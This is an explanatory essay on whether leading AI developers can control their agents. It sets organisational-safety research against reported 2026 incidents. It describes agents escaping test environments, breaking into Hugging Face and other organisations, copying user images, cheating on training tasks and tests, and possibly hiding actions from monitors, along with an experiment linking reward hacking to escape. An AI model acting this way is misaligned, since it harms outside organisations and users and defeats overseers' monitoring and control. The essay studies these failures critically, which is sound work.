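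The plotters would also have to govern after seizing power. A country needs people to run power stations, deliver food and collect taxes, and many of them might refuse to work for the new rulers. Unless AI could do most of those jobs, the plotters could take over the ministries and still have few people obey them.

Davidson and his co-authors want outsiders to check models for secret loyalties, several institutions to share access to the most powerful systems, and AI to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause would not permit a coup, but if a model obeys every order, the person giving the orders decides what is lawful. A developer's limits could restrain a president but not the developer's own executives, who can train another model without those limits. Refusals would protect the public from both the president and the executives only if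 the developer could make them reliable and nobody could secretly remove them.

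## Can a leading developer control its own systems?

A developer's promise to keep its AI within limits is only as reliable as its ability to enforce those limits in its own laboratory. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic found that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Neither company had told its agents to do this, and some of the break-ins went unnoticed for months.

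For decades, operators of nuclear reactors, aircraft carriers and spacecraft have faced a similar problem in running powerful systems that no single person fully understands. Researchers disagree about whether good management can make such systems safe.

### Accidents that careful people cannot prevent

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, so their parts can interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure causes the next before anyone has time to think. A university is complex, but a problem in one department may take weeks to affect another. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough for engineers to see what is going wrong.

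Nuclear power stations have both properties. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel showed only whether the system had signaled the valve to close, but the operators thought it showed whether the valve was closed. Another instrument made them think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

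Perrow thought managers of such systems face a dilemma, because their complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while their tight coupling requires strict central orders that everyone follows without delay. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest.

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that should have had many accidents by Perrow's account but had few. They spent time with air traffic controllers, at a nuclear power station and on US Navy aircraft carriers, where jets land on a short deck crowded with fuel and weapons. The crews seemed to escape Perrow's dilemma by changing who made decisions as conditions changed. Senior staff made most decisions in quiet periods, but in dangerous moments whoever knew most about the problem took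 charge, and on a carrier even a very junior sailor could stop a landing.

Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist who worked with Roberts, attributed much of this to habits of attention. Good crews treat a small error as a sign that something larger may be wrong, and their commanders reward people who report mistakes. In a story often told in this research, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on deck. The crew sent airborne jets to land elsewhere while they searched for it, and the next day the sailor received a formal commendation.

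These researchers chose their cases because they were successful, so they could not tell how many careless organisations had also succeeded by luck. The crews were also well practised at a fairly stable task. A carrier makes thousands of landings with the same type of aircraft, but a frontier developer runs a new model every few months, and what its staff learned from the last one may mislead them about the next.

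### How NASA got used to a fault

Rubber rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of the rings. The design did not allow for any erosion, but the engineers calculated that a ring could lose more material than this one had and still seal the joint, so the shuttle kept flying. When later flights damaged more rings, the engineers compared the new damage with the damage they had already accepted.

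On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning because the forecast was unusually cold and rubber seals poorly when cold. NASA managers disputed the engineers' evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its crew of seven died.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although many people had concluded that they knowingly broke them to stay on schedule. She called what went wrong the normalisation of deviance, in which people see something that should not happen, find a reason to accept it, and then judge the next surprise against it. In her account, schedules and budgets mattered mainly because they shaped what everyone had come to consider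 normal.

The warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. Engineers on any complicated project accept many oddities that never hurt anyone, and a space agency that stopped for all of them would not fly. But NASA later made a very similar mistake. Pieces of insulating foam had hit shuttles for years without causing a disaster, and in 2003 a piece fatally damaged *Columbia*.

### Bears and nuclear weapons

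Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, used the safety record of American nuclear weapons to test Perrow's theory against that of the Berkeley researchers. He wrote in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that he had expected the Berkeley theory to do well, because the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and there had been no accidental nuclear war.

The archives contained far more close calls than he expected. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and raised the alarm. The alarm spread to other bases, including Volk Field in Wisconsin, where someone had wired it wrongly, so it sent the pilots of nuclear-armed fighters to their planes. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. The alarm was a safety device, and it had caused the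 danger, as Perrow would predict.

Sagan also found that the armed forces often learned little from such events, because commanders could protect their careers by hiding a near miss or blaming someone junior. He concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. A defender of the Berkeley view could reply that somebody caught all these errors in time. The argument is hard to settle because Perrow does not say how often accidents should happen, so a long safe record cannot prove him wrong.

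### How much does safety culture matter?

Researchers have much more data on ordinary workplaces. They measure "safety climate" by asking employees how seriously their organisation takes safety, then compare the answers with accident records. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne et al., 2010) pooled many such studies and found a correlation of about −0.24 between an organisation's safety climate and its later injuries. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley et al., 2009) found a stronger correlation, about −0.39, for the safety climate shared by members of a work group.

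Suppose half of all workplaces have a good safety climate, and half have few injuries. With a correlation of −0.24, about 62% of the workplaces with a good climate would be in the low-injury half, compared with 38% of the others. The difference is useful, but many workplaces with a good climate would still have a lot of injuries.

Injuries also affect safety climate, which accounts for some of the link between the two. Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted safety climate slightly better than climate predicted later injuries, probably because people who have seen a colleague get hurt think less of their employer. Employees' ratings of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries more reliably than their other ratings did.

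Most workplace injuries come from common accidents such as falls and cuts, so their rate may be a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. A panel led by former secretary of state James Baker later found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were also safe from explosions. An AI company could make the same mistake if it judged its control over its agents by how rarely its chatbot offends a customer.

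### Who could overrule Sam Altman?

If management's commitment matters so much, someone has to be able to replace managers who lack it. On paper, OpenAI had an unusually strong arrangement for this. A non-profit board controlled the company and had to put the mission of making AI benefit humanity ahead of any duty to investors.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two members were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who resigned the same day. By the following Wednesday Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four who had dismissed him had agreed to leave the board.

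OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, but it needed the staff to keep the company running, and they could leave for Microsoft. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, supplied its computing power and had rights to use its technology. It offered Altman a job and then offered jobs to his staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. They also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman but later signed the employees' letter.

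Helen Toner, another of the four, reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. But a collapse would not have stopped the work, because much of the staff would have continued it at Microsoft.

The board also handled the dismissal badly. It gave employees almost no explanation, and a clear account of what Altman had done might have won some of them over. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information for years and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board found that the directors had acted within their powers but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a board stopped a launch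 because a model was dangerous and explained why.

OpenAI has changed its structure since then. In 2024 it created a board safety and security committee that can delay a release. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose against profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. Microsoft held slightly more shares but lost its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts, so it has less power to decide a future dispute.

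The foundation still has the legal power that the old board had, but anyone who used it would face many more employees and investors than the old board did, with far more money at stake. Selling shares to the public would add more people with an interest in growth. Infostart's *Próbaperek* ("Test cases", 2026) reports that OpenAI has postponed its stock-market listing because of safety concerns.

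### Seven weeks of warnings

The most serious case of 2026 was the break-in at the website Hugging Face, which drew European regulators' attention. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The models were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but they left it to look for the test answers on Hugging Face's systems.

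OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* of 26 August describes what its staff knew and what they decided. It gives these dates, all in 2026.

| Date | What staff at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Tests and training continued |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a test in which agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
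| 5–6 July | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal software server, which had crashed | Staff rebuilt the server, fixed the flaw and told its supplier |
| 7 July | The server was working again | Staff restarted the tests |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to evidence linking the agents to the attack on Hugging Face | Staff stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, more than six weeks after the first sighting and two weeks after the decision to let the test continue. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI worked out on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended, that its agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly the next day, as The Record's *OpenAI models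 behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* also reports.

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including test tasks that were impossible to complete, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their assigned tasks. This fits Perrow's account of accidents, since none of the three was alarming alone and nobody had planned for the combination.

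But the confluence was less unexpected by July than it had been in May. The person who let the test continue on 27 June attributed the alert to the hacking that agents were expected to do in a hacking test. This looks like the normalisation of deviance, although the engineers Vaughan studied took years to get used to their fault and OpenAI had only weeks. Poor communication may be a better explanation. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered. Others in the company did know, but they either lacked the authority to stop the tests or did not use it.

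A junior sailor on the *Carl Vinson* would have had that authority. OpenAI has since moved some way towards the navy's approach. If its monitors raise a severe alarm and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to show that flying was dangerous on the night before the *Challenger* launch.

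The company is also extending its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out before they act. It says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This may well be true, but the next attack may look different and would be harder to catch than one already studied in detail.

OpenAI asked METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, for an independent analysis. They published 91 pages, but OpenAI had limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers how the agents planned and carried out the attack, but not May and June, when managers could have prevented it. The public therefore relies mostly on OpenAI's account of what the managers knew. The account is fairly unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it more believable.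 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises it as one of several missed warnings.

Some employees had worried about security for much longer. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* ("OpenAI, warned for years by its own employees"), five people told Reuters that staff had taken concerns to executives and the board. Staff complained that too many people could read internal documents, and that researchers often changed the company's testing tools without a proper security check. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*, had warned in 2023 that the Chinese government might get hold of OpenAI's technology. OpenAI says that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access. The five sources are anonymous, and most large companies have employees who think security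 is too lax, but Weick would still have wanted to know what happened to the people who complained.

### Break-ins that nobody was looking for

Anthropic discovered a similar problem only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to check. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during security tests. The tests ran in an outside company's environment, which someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. The earliest incident was in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, so it went undetected for about three months. Once it began checking, Anthropic found and disclosed all three incidents within nine days.

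Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The company was already spending heavily on security. In April it had begun a drive that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new product features, but the drive overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners.

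Anthropic also describes a problem that began in training. Reinforcement learning improves a model by giving it tasks and rewarding good results. If a task has a loophole, the model may learn to cheat. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing these tasks faster than it could check them. It stopped all changes for about a month from April and found problems in more than 10% of the sets of tasks it was using. Even then, reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, and faulty tasks stayed in use too long.

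Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating, to see what such faults can do. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Several of Anthropic's ordinary models did not behave as badly in these simulations. The company stresses that cheating in training is not the only cause of such behaviour, but the experiment links a management problem (too much work and too few checks) to how a model acts later.

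The Australian case concerns Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. According to Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* ("Photos that users uploaded to ChatGPT were scattered around"), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that OpenAI's agents had gained unauthorised access to a national health data portal in June 2026. OpenAI began a broad review of its agents' activity only after the Hugging Face attack. Unless someone at the company noticed the access when it happened, Australia cannot have heard about it for at least three weeks. The Australian government had not taken part in any test and had no contract covering it, yet it depended on a foreign company to search the company's own records.

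That search is still uncovering incidents. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations and was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). The company considers the Hugging Face case the worst it has found. It also discovered that agents had copied 53 images from ChatGPT users to outside websites, but it could not tell those users because it had removed the information linking the images to their accounts. On 16 September OpenAI published principles for disclosing such incidents and promised to be open about them even before it knows how serious they are.

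Google and Meta have admitted incidents too. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* notes that both companies and Anthropic traced theirs to test environments connected to the internet by mistake, while OpenAI's agents worked around restrictions. Meta's case involved Irregular, an outside testing firm. Developers hire such firms partly to make their models safer, so this is another example of a safety measure creating a new risk.

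### Have the pauses ended?

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after these incidents. Nearly all of it has started again.

| What stopped | When it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training of new models for release | After the July attack, for two weeks | Smaller-scale work resumed in August |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | After the July attack | Restarted on 28 August |
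| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | September, after another escape | Restarted on 1 October |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Shelved |
| Outside security tests of Anthropic's unreleased models | After the July disclosure | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic's riskier reinforcement-learning tasks | For several weeks in summer | Mostly resumed by 31 August |

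The August pause disrupted OpenAI's work. The company wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Mia Glaese, who leads its safety and alignment work, said in August that it was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. Two weeks is also a long time when the best model typically keeps its place for about seven weeks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing down one of its own models because of what it might do in a cyberattack.

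Despite the pause, OpenAI launched its next flagship model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks under the company's own safety rules. This means the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI judged its new safeguards good enough to release Astra anyway, and began the release two days later, according to AFP.

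OpenAI supported that decision with a test based on the July attack. The test gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, tried to do so in 56% of cases, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement if Astra behaves the same way outside the test. But a model that has learned to avoid one kind of cheating can still find another, and OpenAI designed and graded the test itself.

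Later that month, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its flagship, after it did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

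The shelved release is better evidence of self-control than either pause. After July, OpenAI was under worldwide scrutiny and could hardly have continued as before. GPT-6.1 Astra, however, had not attacked anyone, as far as outsiders know, and OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold. The behavior that led OpenAI to shelve the model might also have hurt sales, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

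During the September pause, OpenAI used its own agents to attack its defences and fixed the flaws they found. It restarted training on 1 October but did not announce this until the 23rd, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood said a trial review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Nobody outside OpenAI therefore had the job of deciding whether it was safe to restart.

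Anthropic deserves a different sort of credit for its staff transfers. It began them in April, three months before any disclosure, because its security team thought the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. In February it had also discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing signs of cheating. Weick would recognise this instinct to treat a small oddity as serious. But Anthropic then barely monitored outside tests for months, which suggests that good habits in one department do not automatically spread to others.

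Anthropic's public position on pausing moved in the other direction. In August it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a role reversal, since Anthropic had long been seen as more cautious than OpenAI. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time.

### Do the leaders govern themselves better than the rest?

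The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grades AI companies on their safety practices about twice a year. Seven researchers and governance specialists graded nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. They used public documents and companies' survey answers to judge the companies on 37 indicators in six areas.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Best of the other six |
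|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | C− |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ |

"Existential safety" covers preparations for AI that could threaten humanity as a whole. Overall, Anthropic got a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. These three, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are among the most capable developers, and they did best in every area. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the previous edition found the same thing, with the top companies pulling further ahead.

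One reason may be money. A company with thousands of employees can spare 150 engineers for security and pay people to write safety plans and answer questionnaires. Leaders also attract more attention from journalists and governments, which gives them more reason to have good answers. But wealth isn't enough, since xAI failed despite having one of the richest backers in the world.

The method favours companies that publish a lot. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, so the reviewers had less information about them. Mistral, which publishes open-weight models, objected that the framework does not suit its way of working. A company that can't monitor or withdraw a model after release will lose marks for not doing so, although this is arguably the risk the index should record. The institute also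 has its own view on AI development, having organised an open letter in 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

Above all, the index grades policies, which may not describe how staff respond to an alarm on a Saturday night. OpenAI received a C+ for risk assessment when the grades came out on 7 July, the day it restarted its security tests and four days before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its staff had already seen most of the warning signs, but the reviewers could not have known about them. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly notes that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

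OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have admitted break-ins and most of their competitors have not, but this doesn't show that leaders are worse than other developers at controlling their systems. An incident becomes public only if it happens, somebody notices and the company admits it. Suppose one developer has 50 incidents, notices 80% of them and discloses all of those. Another has 100, notices 10% and discloses half of those. The first looks eight times as dangerous, with 40 public incidents against five, although it had half as many. Anthropic's public total was zero until it looked for incidents, which shows how much these counts depend on noticing.

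Leading developers are at a disadvantage because they meet new dangers first. Nobody had seen hundreds of agents organise an attack without permission before July 2026, so OpenAI could not have copied anyone else's precautions. The Berkeley researchers studied aircraft carriers and power stations, whose operators could rely on years of experience with much the same equipment. A company at the frontier loses that advantage each time it builds something new.

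Commercial pressure also seems to affect the leaders' promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous. OpenAI then paused twice within three months. A company may prefer to decide case by case, and may decide well, but employees and outsiders find it harder to object when they have no promise to hold it to.

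The evidence supports a limited case for the leaders. They have better policies than most of their competitors and have usually disclosed serious failures within days of discovering them, but they have been much worse at discovering them. No comparison yet adjusts for how capable each company's models are, and a developer with weaker models could be far more careless and still have nothing to report. If the best open-weight models stay about six months behind, some of the companies with the lowest grades will have models in early 2027 as capable as the leaders' models of July 2026. Those companies will be able to read OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of what went wrong, an advantage OpenAI did not have.
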